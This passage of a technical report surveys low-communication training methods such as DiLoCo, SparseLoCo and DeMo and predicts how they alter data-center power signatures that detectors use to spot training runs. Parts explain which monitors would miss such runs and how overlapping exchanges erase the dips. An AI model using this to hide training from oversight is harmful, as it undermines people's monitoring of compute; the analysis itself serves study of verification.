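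Raising H, the number of steps between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. The method also tolerated unreliable links. When each worker had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Adding workers brought diminishing returns. Going from one worker to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but going from eight to 64 lowered it only to 14.96, even though the larger run used eight times as much data and compute.

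### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces average traffic but still sends the whole model at once while all the workers wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to address this.

First, the workers exchange the model in parts of three layers each. They still exchange each part every H steps, but at different times for different parts. With H = 100 and two parts, for example, they would exchange one part at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. A model with 24 layers has eight parts, so the largest burst is an eighth as big, but the workers exchange a part every 12 or 13 steps.

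Second, the workers keep training during the exchange. A worker sends its differences for one part, takes one or more inner steps, and applies the outer step when the average arrives. By then its own copy of that part has changed, so it can blend that copy with the updated one, for instance by taking their midpoint. Delays of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend no more than five steps, because longer delays save hardly any more time.

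The third change is to send each difference as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for the size. The workers still average the differences at 32-bit precision, and the researchers found no loss of quality at any model size they tried.

The total saving comes from exchanging every 100 steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of 100, and sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which cuts it by another factor of four. In the largest comparison, a billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens with two workers, synchronous training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes. Both reached a loss of 2.45. The researchers estimated that on a link of one gigabit per second, training would take 1,097 hours synchronously and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 6.75 hours on a perfect network. These estimates assume an idealized system, and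 two workers are the easiest case for any method of this kind.

Each worker also has to store the last shared parameters and the momentum v for the outer step. This adds two thirds to the memory that synchronous training needs for its parameters and AdamW averages. In the streaming version, a chip needs only one part of this extra data at a time and can leave the rest in the server's ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this reduces the increase in memory use on the chips from two thirds to about 2%.

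### Sending only the largest changes

Douillard and colleagues also tried to reduce traffic by setting some of the differences to zero before sending them. This made the model clearly worse, even when they kept the largest differences. Two other methods avoid the problem by storing what a worker did not send and adding it to later messages, a technique called error feedback.

*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) reduces the amount of data workers send when they exchange updates at every step. Each worker keeps its own running total of past gradients, called its momentum. At each step it adds the new gradient, divides the total into blocks of 64 by 64 values and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG compression does with a picture. The worker sends only the k strongest patterns in each block and subtracts some or all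 of what it sent from its momentum. The remainder stays in the momentum and can grow large enough to send later. All workers then combine the patterns they receive, reverse the transform and make the same update.

Peng and colleagues used DeMo to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 GPUs. With k = 8, each GPU sent 28 MB per step, compared with 2,417 MB in ordinary synchronous training. Scores on three benchmarks were about the same or slightly better. However, the workers still have to communicate at every step.

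SparseLoCo combines small messages with rare ones. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, start with DiLoCo's H inner steps and then replace the outer momentum with a buffer e on each worker. With a decay factor β of 0.95, worker i computes

e_i = β · e_i + Δ_i

message_i = the largest entries of e_i, rounded to 2 bits each

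e_i = e_i − message_i

The workers average the messages, multiply the result by a step size, and subtract it from the shared parameters. They choose the largest entries separately within each block of 4,096 values, so that each entry's position takes fewer bits to describe. Even so, the positions take up most of the message. In a model with 512 million parameters, sending 3.12% of the entries means sending 16 million values. At 2 bits each, these values take up 4 MB of a 17 MB message.

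Sarfi and colleagues found that simply adding this kind of selection to DiLoCo worked badly. They suspect that the outer momentum preserves the few large changes that get through, which then dominate later updates. The buffer can replace the outer momentum because it also accumulates changes over several rounds. Removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo without a replacement raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868.

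The table compares the methods on the 512-million-parameter model, with eight workers, 10 billion tokens and H = 15 for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. The last column is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Loss | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous AdamW | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
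| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo nearly matched synchronous training with about 900 times less traffic. *Covenant-72B* (2026) later reported using the method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

DeMo did much worse here than in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. Their runs had about ten times as many steps, which may have given DeMo more time to send the changes it had held back. Results from short runs, including SparseLoCo's good result, may therefore not hold for long ones.

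### How quality changes with scale

Charles and colleagues tested whether DiLoCo still works for larger models. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight workers and H = 30, and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination. They trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so unlike in the original experiment, the total amount of data did not grow with the number of workers. They then used the trends in these results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

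The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of synchronous training.

| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More workers make the model worse, but the penalty is smaller for larger models. With two workers, DiLoCo overtakes synchronous training at 2.4 billion parameters. However, this improvement with size appears to level off. With four workers, the loss was 0.26% higher than in synchronous training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. The two largest models used predicted settings instead of tuned ones, so these small differences may not mean much.

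Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L with P parameters and M workers:

L = 19.226 · P^(−0.0985) · M^(0.0116)

Under the formula, doubling the model size lowers the loss by 6.6%, and doubling the number of workers raises it by 0.8%. The formula is only a rough guide because it applies the same 0.8% increase to models of every size. At 2.4 billion parameters, the measured increase was closer to 0.5% per doubling of workers.

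These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. At 2.4 billion parameters, using eight workers raises loss by 1.1%, about as much as cutting the compute budget by a fifth would, based on the researchers' curve for synchronous training. That is a substantial sacrifice for a company with one big data center, but perhaps acceptable for a group that cannot assemble so many chips in one place.

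In a separate test, Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300. Exchanging at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results, presumably because the outer momentum then acts on single noisy steps. Beyond H = 1, loss rose slowly with H, and more slowly for larger models. They conclude that large models can synchronize quite rarely. They also calculated that keeping the chips of a 10-billion-parameter run computing at least half of the time would require a bandwidth of 105 gigabits per second for synchronous training, 1.4 with H = 100 and 0.5 with H = 300.

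DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches than synchronous training could use efficiently. A larger batch means fewer steps for the same data, so a developer with enough chips can finish sooner. This advantage remained even on fast networks.

Other results are less favorable. Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-parameter model with H = 50 and found a loss of 2.81 with eight workers, 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32, compared with 2.69 for synchronous training. The gap with eight workers is 4.5%, well above the 1.7% that Charles and colleagues measured for a model of similar size with H = 30. One likely reason is that the run had only 2,445 inner steps, enough for fewer than 50 outer steps. SparseLoCo reduced the losses to 2.78, 2.80 and 2.88, but loss still rose with the number of workers.

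### The nanochat test

Most of these studies judged a model by its loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. A chatbot then goes through further stages to learn to hold conversations and follow instructions. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained with DiLoCo gets through these stages equally well. They used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's compact open-source program, which covers every stage of building a small chatbot.

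They trained a model with about 550 million parameters on eight GPUs, each acting as one worker. H was 100 in pretraining and 30 afterwards. Pretraining went smoothly, but the DiLoCo model finished it with a combined benchmark score of 0.179, somewhat below the synchronous model's 0.207. The gap then grew much wider. After the final stage, the synchronous model correctly answered 44% of the questions in an easy science test and 33% in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the DiLoCo model correctly answered 24% and 25%. Both tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so the DiLoCo model did no better than guessing.

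Acker and colleagues also trained a hybrid model, using DiLoCo for pretraining and synchronous training for all later stages. It did just as badly, so the damage must have come from pretraining. They suggest that the workers' internal representations of language drifted apart, and that averaging them produced a model that predicts text fairly well but has no coherent structure for later training to build on. They did not test this explanation directly.

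A simpler possibility is that the run was just a poor example of DiLoCo. Its pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the synchronous model. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 with the same number of workers and a model of the same size, although they synchronized every 30 steps rather than every 100. Acker and colleagues took their settings from that earlier work and did not tune them for nanochat, which also uses a different inner optimizer for some of its parameters.

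A later result supports this reading. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper on a variant whose workers need not keep pace with each other, put a 5-billion-parameter model through the same kind of further training. The DiLoCo model scored 35.4 in mathematics, against 23.8 for the synchronous one, and was about equal in coding and multilingual questions. It did worse on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4), but none of its scores collapsed. However, this model was nine times larger, had trained on a trillion tokens and had exchanged each of its parts every 24 steps, so the result does not show that a small model with H = 100 would be safe. The Google team concludes that further training does not repair a gap left by pretraining, which makes even a modest loss of quality during pretraining worth avoiding.

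### Why workers drift apart

Workers start each round with identical parameters and then train on different data. Each worker's changes are partly useful to all workers and partly specific to its own examples. Averaging the changes keeps the shared part and shrinks the specific parts, which point in different directions and largely cancel.

In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues measured the angles between the workers' changes and found that the changes pointed in more similar directions when H was 1,000 steps than when it was 250. They suggest that the random errors of single steps average out over a long round, leaving the general direction in which all workers are heading. Longer rounds therefore increase drift mainly because each worker moves further alone, so the models can end up further apart even if they are moving in roughly the same direction.

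Distance between the workers' models is a problem because averaging two good models does not always produce a good one. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is a set of parameters. Models that start from the same point tend to stay in the same valley. If the valley is straight, the midpoint between two models on its floor is also on the floor, but if the valley bends, the midpoint may be up on its side, where the loss is higher. Short rounds keep the models close enough together that the bend has little effect.

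Training gets harder with more workers. Douillard and colleagues found that when workers had different kinds of data, the length of their average change was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, as it would be if the individual changes were nearly uncorrelated. Sixteen workers would then produce an average half as long as four would. This probably helps explain why Charles and colleagues needed a larger outer step size with more workers. If the total batch size is fixed, adding workers also gives each one a smaller share, so its steps are noisier. Increasing the total batch size avoids this, but a run with a fixed amount of data then has fewer steps.

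*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) compares the way DiLoCo gets worse with more workers and larger H to a known problem in model merging, where researchers combine several fine-tuned versions of a model into one. The changes in different versions interfere with each other, and the interference gets worse with more versions and longer fine-tuning.

They therefore borrowed a remedy from that field. Their method, IsoLoCo, breaks the combined change to each layer into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong ones don't dominate. It beat ordinary DiLoCo in tests with up to 128 workers, and its lead grew with the number of workers. It considerably narrowed the gap with synchronous training but did not close it in general. At least part of the quality loss therefore comes from how DiLoCo combines the workers'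 changes, and better ways of combining them may make larger values of H practical.

### What limits H

Developers choose H by weighing quality against waiting time. In the earlier billion-parameter example, each step takes one second and each exchange takes 16 seconds. The workers spend 14% of their time waiting if H is 100, 3% if it is 500 and 1.6% if it is 1,000. Raising H from 500 to 1,000 saves hardly any time and makes the model slightly worse. The best H is larger for a bigger model or a slower link.

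The length of the run also limits H. The 64,000 steps of the original experiment contain 128 outer steps with H = 500, but only 32 with H = 2,000. With β = 0.9, the momentum takes about ten outer steps to build up, so a run with only 32 gets little benefit from it.

*AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that adapts the interval between exchanges during training. In a test that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with eight workers, the method used 49 exchanges, compared with 65 for DiLoCo, and scored about five points higher on two reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. This suggests that the timing of the exchanges matters as well as their number. On a test of following instructions, the method scored four points lower than synchronous training.

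Workers may not need to synchronize exactly. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), their copies of the model remain slightly different after each round. The resulting models came close to those from ordinary DiLoCo, and the workers spent less time waiting.

Better compression and overlapping reduce the need for a large H. When exchanges are small or take place during computation, a developer can synchronize more often and get a better model. Recent experiments have accordingly used smaller values than the original DiLoCo's H = 500: 30 and 100 in the main tests of Streaming DiLoCo, 15 and 50 in those of SparseLoCo, and 24 in Google's latest variant.

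## What rare synchronization does to the power trace

Nobody appears to have published a measured power trace of a DiLoCo-style run. Among the closest studies, *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) ran DiLoCo on an eight-GPU server but measured how much the exchanges delayed users' requests to other models on the same machine. *PowerScale* (2026), which describes training across several sites with rare exchanges, reports how much energy a model takes to reach a given accuracy. Wang and colleagues published detailed traces, but only of ordinary fine-tuning and inference.

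The effects described below are therefore predictions based on the measured behavior of synchronous training and the timing of real low-communication runs, and a good recording could prove them wrong. Wang and colleagues divide the rate at which a server's total power ramps up or down by the sum of the rates for its separate chips. The ratio is 1 if the chips' power changes together and lower if the changes partly cancel. Calculating the same ratio for workers instead of chips would help test the predictions by showing how closely the workers stay synchronized between exchanges.

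### The inner beat

DiLoCo makes only the exchange between workers rare. The chips inside a large worker still run an all-reduce at every inner step, so the worker's power trace should look just like that of a synchronous run of the same size. A worker that matches the earlier 100 MW example, with one-second steps, would keep the 30 MW swing and the 15.5 MW line at 1 Hz. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* also attributes some of the power drops in synchronous training to chips writing updated parameters to memory and loading new data, which DiLoCo workers do too.

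The line tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built applies to such a worker, since the worker is synchronous internally and its cadence lies in the search band.

The real runs so far have had much smaller workers and much slower steps. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 servers across three continents, each with eight H100s. A hundred inner steps took about 38 minutes, or 23 seconds each. In *Covenant-72B*, 30 inner steps took 20 minutes, or 40 seconds each. *Agora* (2026), another project that trained a model over the internet, reports steps of about 50 seconds. The steps are long because a few chips process a large batch with a large model. A typical Covenant worker had eight GPUs, which put almost 400,000 tokens through a 72-billion-parameter model at every step.

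These steps correspond to cadences of 0.044, 0.025 and 0.02 Hz, so an observer who searches only the usual band would miss them. Searching lower frequencies requires longer recordings, because five minutes contain only 13 of the 23-second steps and six of the 50-second ones, while an hour contains 158 and 72. The power trace may also contain faster ripples. In both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, each GPU stores only a share of the model and collects the rest from neighboring GPUs as needed, so the chips in a server exchange data many times within one step. It is unclear whether these exchanges produce a visible line in the spectrum.

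The beat nearly disappears if each worker is a single chip, as in the experiment by Twelftree and colleagues, because the chip has no others to wait for. But the model then has to fit on one chip, and theirs had 135 million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as Covenant-72B.

The optimizer update should remain visible to a chip probe, because each chip updates its parameters at every inner step whether or not the workers communicate. However, Gargiulo and Kulp made only five-second recordings and chose the settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. Only about one five-second recording in five would catch an update with 23-second steps, and one in eight with 40-second steps. To be sure of catching one, a probe would have to record for at least one whole step.

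### The outer dip

The outer steps add a second, much slower rhythm. Suppose workers take H = 500 inner steps of one second each, then wait 20 seconds for the exchange. Power dips once every 520 seconds, or at 0.0019 Hz, which is about 150 times lower than the bottom of the usual search band. The cycle is longer than a five-minute window, so 38% of such windows would contain no part of a dip and none could contain two.

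But the dip is deep, because the chips have nothing to compute for 20 seconds, whereas in an ordinary all-reduce they wait for only a fraction of a second. If the chips of the 100 MW worker fall to the idle level of an H100, about a seventh of its design limit, their power drops from an average of 91 MW to about 14 MW. The real dip would probably be somewhat shallower, because the servers still do some work during synchronization. In INTELLECT-1, the CPUs average the differences and apply the outer update while the GPUs wait, and in Covenant-72B the GPUs themselves compress the differences before sending them.

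A dip like this is easier to find in the trace than in the spectrum. The formula for a two-level wave gives the line at 0.0019 Hz an amplitude of 5.9 MW, only 8% of the depth of the dip, because a short dip in a long cycle spreads its strength over many multiples of that frequency, up to about 0.05 Hz. In the trace, a 77 MW drop that lasts 20 seconds is obvious even in readings from a slow meter. A one-minute average could fall by as much as 26 MW.

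The pause should have little effect on detection of the inner beat. It would fall within four or five of the 36 overlapping frames in a five-minute window. If those frames contributed nothing, a steady line with 20 times the median power would score about 2.6 on the line tracker instead of 3.0, still far above the threshold.

The length of the pause depends on the link and the amount of data. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) reports that an all-reduce of 1.07 GB among six machines in western Europe took 8.3 seconds. At that rate, a 20-second pause is long enough to exchange 2.6 GB, and 10 GB would take 77 seconds. INTELLECT-1 exchanged about 10 GB, at one byte per parameter. Its median exchange took 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds across continents.

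| Run | Inner step | Inner cadence | H | Pause | Outer rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 s | 1 Hz | 500 | 20 s | 0.0019 Hz |
| INTELLECT-1, United States | 23 s | 0.044 Hz | 100 | 103 s | 0.0004 Hz |
| INTELLECT-1, worldwide | 23 s | 0.044 Hz | 100 | 469 s | 0.0004 Hz |
| Covenant-72B | 40 s | 0.025 Hz | 30 | about 70 s | 0.0008 Hz |

The dips need not recur at regular intervals. Twelftree and colleagues let H vary between 128 and 512 so that exchanges could avoid busy moments for users. *PowerScale* postpones an exchange while a model is changing little and starts one when the changes have grown large. Power would still dip during each exchange, but the dips would not produce a narrow spectral line.

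A dip does not prove that a site is using low-communication training either. According to Jensen and colleagues, checkpoints, restarts and faults make large synchronous clusters shed most of their load every few minutes, so a 20-second pause every nine minutes looks much like a pause to save a checkpoint.

Newer variants shorten the dip or remove it. If the workers exchange the model in eight parts at different times, as in Streaming DiLoCo, the 20-second pause becomes eight pauses of 2.5 seconds, about 65 seconds apart. If they also keep computing during the exchange, there may be no pause. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, only the versions that computed during the exchange could keep the chips computing all the time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a central program collects and returns the updates, and a stalled worker does not hold up the others.

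If GPUs keep computing during an exchange, the power swings of their inner training steps could become slightly larger and slower until the exchange ends. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* found that this kind of overlap raised peak power and slowed computation. But it measured GPUs exchanging data directly over fast links, and the effect is probably much smaller when CPUs send the data over the internet.

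### Several workers behind one meter

Suppose the 100 MW site runs 16 equal workers instead of one. Each worker's power draw then swings by about 1.9 MW. These swings add up to the same 30 MW as in a synchronous run if they happen in step, but partly cancel if their timing is unrelated.

An arrow can represent each beat, with its length showing the size of the swing and its direction showing the timing within the cycle. M arrows of length a that point the same way have a combined length of M · a. If they point in random directions, the average of the squared combined length is M · a², so the typical length is √M · a. Sixteen workers with unrelated timing therefore typically produce four times the swing of one worker, instead of 16 times. At this site that is about 7.5 MW, a quarter of the synchronous swing. The total varies as the workers drift relative to each other, and it exceeds twice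 its typical size about 2% of the time.

A smaller swing is not necessarily harder to detect, because the line tracker compares a line with everything else in the search band, and the workers' irregular fluctuations also grow only with the square root of M. The line should therefore stand out about as clearly as a single worker's if all the workers have nearly the same cadence and consume most of the site's power. Cadences that differ by a few percent still fall into one or two of the tracker's frequency bins.

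Detection gets harder if the site also runs a lot of other computing, because the signal from that work doesn't shrink when the training beat does. In the model of Kimpson and colleagues, inference puts about 10,000 times as much power into the search band as meter noise does, so competing work matters far more than the quality of the meter. Detection also gets harder if the workers' cadences differ widely, as they might with mixed chips, because each worker then produces its own spectral line with a sixteenth of the amplitude of the synchronous one.

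Two simulations give some idea of the size of the effect, though neither includes DiLoCo. In *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026) studied ways to protect the grid from independent training and fine-tuning jobs that share a site with an average demand of 15 MW. Compared with starting each job as early as possible, random delays of up to four seconds reduced the mean square of the fluctuations between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 67%, so the typical swing fell by 43%, although a peak near 1 Hz remained.

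Chaudhary and colleagues simulated a 10 MW facility running many jobs. When all the servers in each job were synchronized, 46% of the fast variation in power fell between 0.2 and 1 Hz. When no servers were synchronized, only 12% did. A DiLoCo site would fall between these two cases, since its chips are synchronized within each worker but not across workers. Chaudhary and colleagues note that no public measurement shows what fraction of servers at a real facility are synchronized.

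The outer dips do not cancel in this way. If all 16 workers wait for the same exchange, the site's power still drops by 77 MW, about ten times the remaining inner swing. The dip would start gradually because the faster workers would fall idle first. If the length of each step varies randomly by 10%, the workers finish a 500-step round with a spread of about two seconds. All of them would resume almost together once the exchange ends, so power would rise more sharply than it fell.

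### How quickly the workers lose their common timing

Because the workers restart together, their first inner steps in each round coincide and their beats add up fully. The all-reduce keeps the chips within each worker in sync, but the workers don't sync with each other until the next outer step, so small timing errors between them accumulate.

Suppose the length of each step varies independently, with a standard deviation of s periods. Independent errors add up with the square root of their number, so after n steps a worker's timing is off by about s√n periods. A full period corresponds to an angle of 2π, which makes the standard deviation of the phase error 2πs√n. The worker's contribution to the common beat is the cosine of its phase error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average cosine is

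common beat = exp(−(2πs√n)² / 2) = exp(−2π²s²n)

With s = 0.1, the common beat falls to 82% of its full strength after one step, 37% after five and 14% after ten. For 16 workers, it drops below the 25% expected from unrelated beats after about seven steps. A site meter would show a strong beat for several seconds after each exchange, then one about a quarter as strong for the rest of the round.

The same random errors widen a single worker's spectral line. Kimpson and colleagues give the width as 2πs² times the cadence, or 0.063 Hz for a cadence of 1 Hz. But the errors don't make the worker's power swing any smaller, because all its chips share them.

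The result depends heavily on s, and the value of 0.1 is uncertain because Ko and Zhu based it on how much GPU utilization varies, not on measured step times. If s is 0.03, the common beat takes about 110 steps to fall to 14%. If s is 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps, and 37% of the beat remains at the end of a 500-step round. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, jobs that started in sync were still closely aligned several minutes later. For half of a common beat to last 500 steps, s would have to be below 0.01. The jobs in that simulation must therefore be much steadier than those of Ko and Zhu, or have timing errors that do not accumulate.

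Lasting differences in speed cause workers to drift apart even if individual steps are very regular. If the workers' speeds differ by a standard deviation of v, their timing errors grow in proportion to n instead of its square root, and the common beat is exp(−2π²v²n²). With v = 0.01, it falls to 14% after 32 steps. A 1% difference is plausible because temperature changes over the day can shift a run's speed by that much. Workers in a real run would therefore probably lose their common timing within a minute or so.

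### Can shared equipment pull workers back into step?

Workers at one site share power and cooling equipment, which could affect their timing. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) analyzes independent training jobs that share a limit on total power. When their combined demand is too high, a control system slows the chips that are computing, so each job's speed depends on what the others are doing.

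A fast control system tends to push the jobs out of sync, because it slows them just when many of them peak together. It synchronizes them only if its response lags by more than half a training step, or 0.5 seconds for a one-second step. Very similar jobs can also settle into groups. If two groups were half a cycle apart, for example, their power swings would cancel at 1 Hz but add at 2 Hz.

This may matter for DiLoCo because its workers can be nearly identical. A common restart also puts them in step, and the theory predicts that jobs already in step can stay locked under conditions where unrelated jobs would not lock. Le Roux Tardif did not analyze this case. If the workers do stay locked, the inner beat at the meter would be much stronger than the square-root rule predicts.

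Sharing a resource is apparently not enough by itself to lock jobs together. In a second paper, *Anonymous sharing is pairwise phase-blind* (2026), Le Roux Tardif proved that if two identical jobs compete for storage or power and the sharing has no delay, the time between their pauses never changes. Larger groups in simulations did not lock together either. When the length of each cycle varied randomly, the gaps between jobs wandered in no particular direction, as in the calculation above. Both papers rely on theory and simulation, without data from a real facility.

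### What remains at each distance

Low-communication training differs most from synchronous training in its effect on the regional grid. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when one synchronous job runs on several campuses, their power draw rises and falls together. DiLoCo workers on different campuses each run on their own timing between exchanges.

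Electric grids have always relied on such differences in timing. In *From Barrier to Bridge*, Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) give the example of a heat wave. Millions of air conditioners run harder, but their compressors switch on and off at different moments, so total demand rises but stays smooth from second to second. They expect swings in the power draw of AI chips to partly cancel in the same way if operators spread the chips over hundreds of sites with independent workloads.

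DiLoCo workers may all pause for the same exchange, so they are not fully independent. Even if their power swings cancel out in total, the grid may not be steadier, because it responds to where power changes as well as how much. In simulations by Ko and Zhu, spreading data centers over more locations could make some oscillations stronger.

If low-communication training erased the power signature, the last column of this table would be empty.

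| Place of measurement | What weakens | What should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip | Little, though long steps require longer recordings | The optimizer update at every inner step |
| Meter on one large worker | The beat stops briefly during a blocking exchange | The full inner beat, plus a deep dip at each blocking exchange |
| Meter on many workers | The inner beat, to about a quarter with 16 unrelated workers | A weaker beat, and outer dips at full depth if the workers wait together |
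| Regional grid | The inner beat that a synchronous run would share between sites | Total energy use, and outer dips if they coincide and are large enough to notice |

The claim is wrong for a probe on a chip and for a meter on one large worker. It is closest to true for a meter on many small workers that keep computing during exchanges. Such a meter might record neither a strong beat nor clear dips. The existing internet runs fall in between. A detector that searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz would probably miss their step cadence, but a meter on a single server might still record it at 0.02 to 0.04 Hz.

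## One training run across several large data centers

In multi-datacenter training, a company spreads one training run over a few large sites. The sites may exchange gradients at every step over dedicated optical fiber, which makes the run synchronous and gives every site the same cadence. They may instead exchange updates only rarely, as in DiLoCo, so that each site is a worker with its own cadence between exchanges. Companies that announce they have linked their data centers often do not say which arrangement they use, or whether the sites share a run at all.

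### Why companies split runs

The main reason to spread a training run across several data centers is electricity. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company built its second large AI site far from the first because it could no longer find enough land and power in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI lists the obstacles to powering a single large site in the United States. Requests to connect a load of more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for a single customer whose demand might disappear. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors carry only 6 or 7 GW over long distances.

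Smaller loads are easier to place. Utilities build their grids for peak demand, so many gas power plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI found 23 in the eastern half of the United States with roughly 300 to 800 MW each to spare, or about 10 GW in total. The one with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates 2% of the electricity it could in a year. These plants probably couldn't all supply that much power to data centers, but they suggest that similar amounts are available in many places.

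Splitting a run also has drawbacks. The company needs permits in several states, and every long link is another possible point of failure. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to turn to distant sites mainly for clusters of more than 10 GW.

Some engineers doubt that such large runs are necessary. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) argues that better training methods have made giant synchronized clusters inessential, and that companies are finishing them mostly because they have already spent the money. Lockwood worked on such clusters at Microsoft and now works for the technology company VAST. In data from a couple of dozen production runs, Lockwood found developers training medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days. That sample may not include the largest developers' biggest runs, and at least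 one of those developers, Meta, is still expanding. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) describes Meta's plan for about a million GPUs working "in lockstep".

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out whether a synchronous run could use all 23 locations. Its design puts a data center near each power plant and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. Each site would process a share of every batch proportional to its computing capacity, and the sites would average their gradients before the next step.

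The design depends on how long a training step takes. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion tokens because larger batches would bring little further benefit. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million steps and has to complete one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

The exchange time has two parts. A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, and the gradients, at 16 bits per parameter, take time to pass through the link. With a capacity of 6 petabits per second (Pbps), or six million gigabits, between neighboring sites, this gives

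4,800 km × 5 µs/km = 24 ms

(72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) / (6 × 10¹⁵ bits/s) = 192 ms

The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds in total, less than 5% of the step. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, the 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Switches add about 28 microseconds at each site.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the GPU racks. The required capacity is also feasible with current engineering. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes links of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of regions in its AI network, though it does not give their length.

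The design is deliberately a hard case because it assumes that the whole run is pretraining. Much of the computing for a modern model goes into generating training data and into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Both are easier than pretraining to divide among distant sites.

### What the companies have disclosed

Google trained the first Gemini model synchronously at several sites. According to Google's account, summarized in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and the groups exchanged results within and between data centers. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings with a combined demand of roughly 40 MW, far below the scale at which Epoch expects companies to need distant sites. *Multi-Datacenter Training*, by the industry analysis firm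 SemiAnalysis, suggests that Google could link its data centers in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model with several gigawatts of power. No comparable account of how Google trained Gemini 4 appears to be public.

OpenAI used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the model's chief system architect, as explaining that no single cluster had enough computing power. Tootoonchian did not specify how far apart the clusters were or how often they exchanged results, so they may have been close together. Choukse and colleagues provide better evidence of synchronous runs across sites in a paper that draws on experience at OpenAI and Microsoft. In a passage Lockwood quotes, they describe large synchronous jobs that occupy most of a data center or "even multiple datacenters in the same grid".

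Microsoft has disclosed the most about its network. It has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at the Atlanta site alone can draw 636 MW. Microsoft says all the GPUs on a job must update the model at the same time, as in a synchronous run.

However, Microsoft does not name any model it has trained across both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes the network as a way to move different kinds of work, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to wherever there is spare capacity. Two linked sites may therefore be running unrelated jobs.

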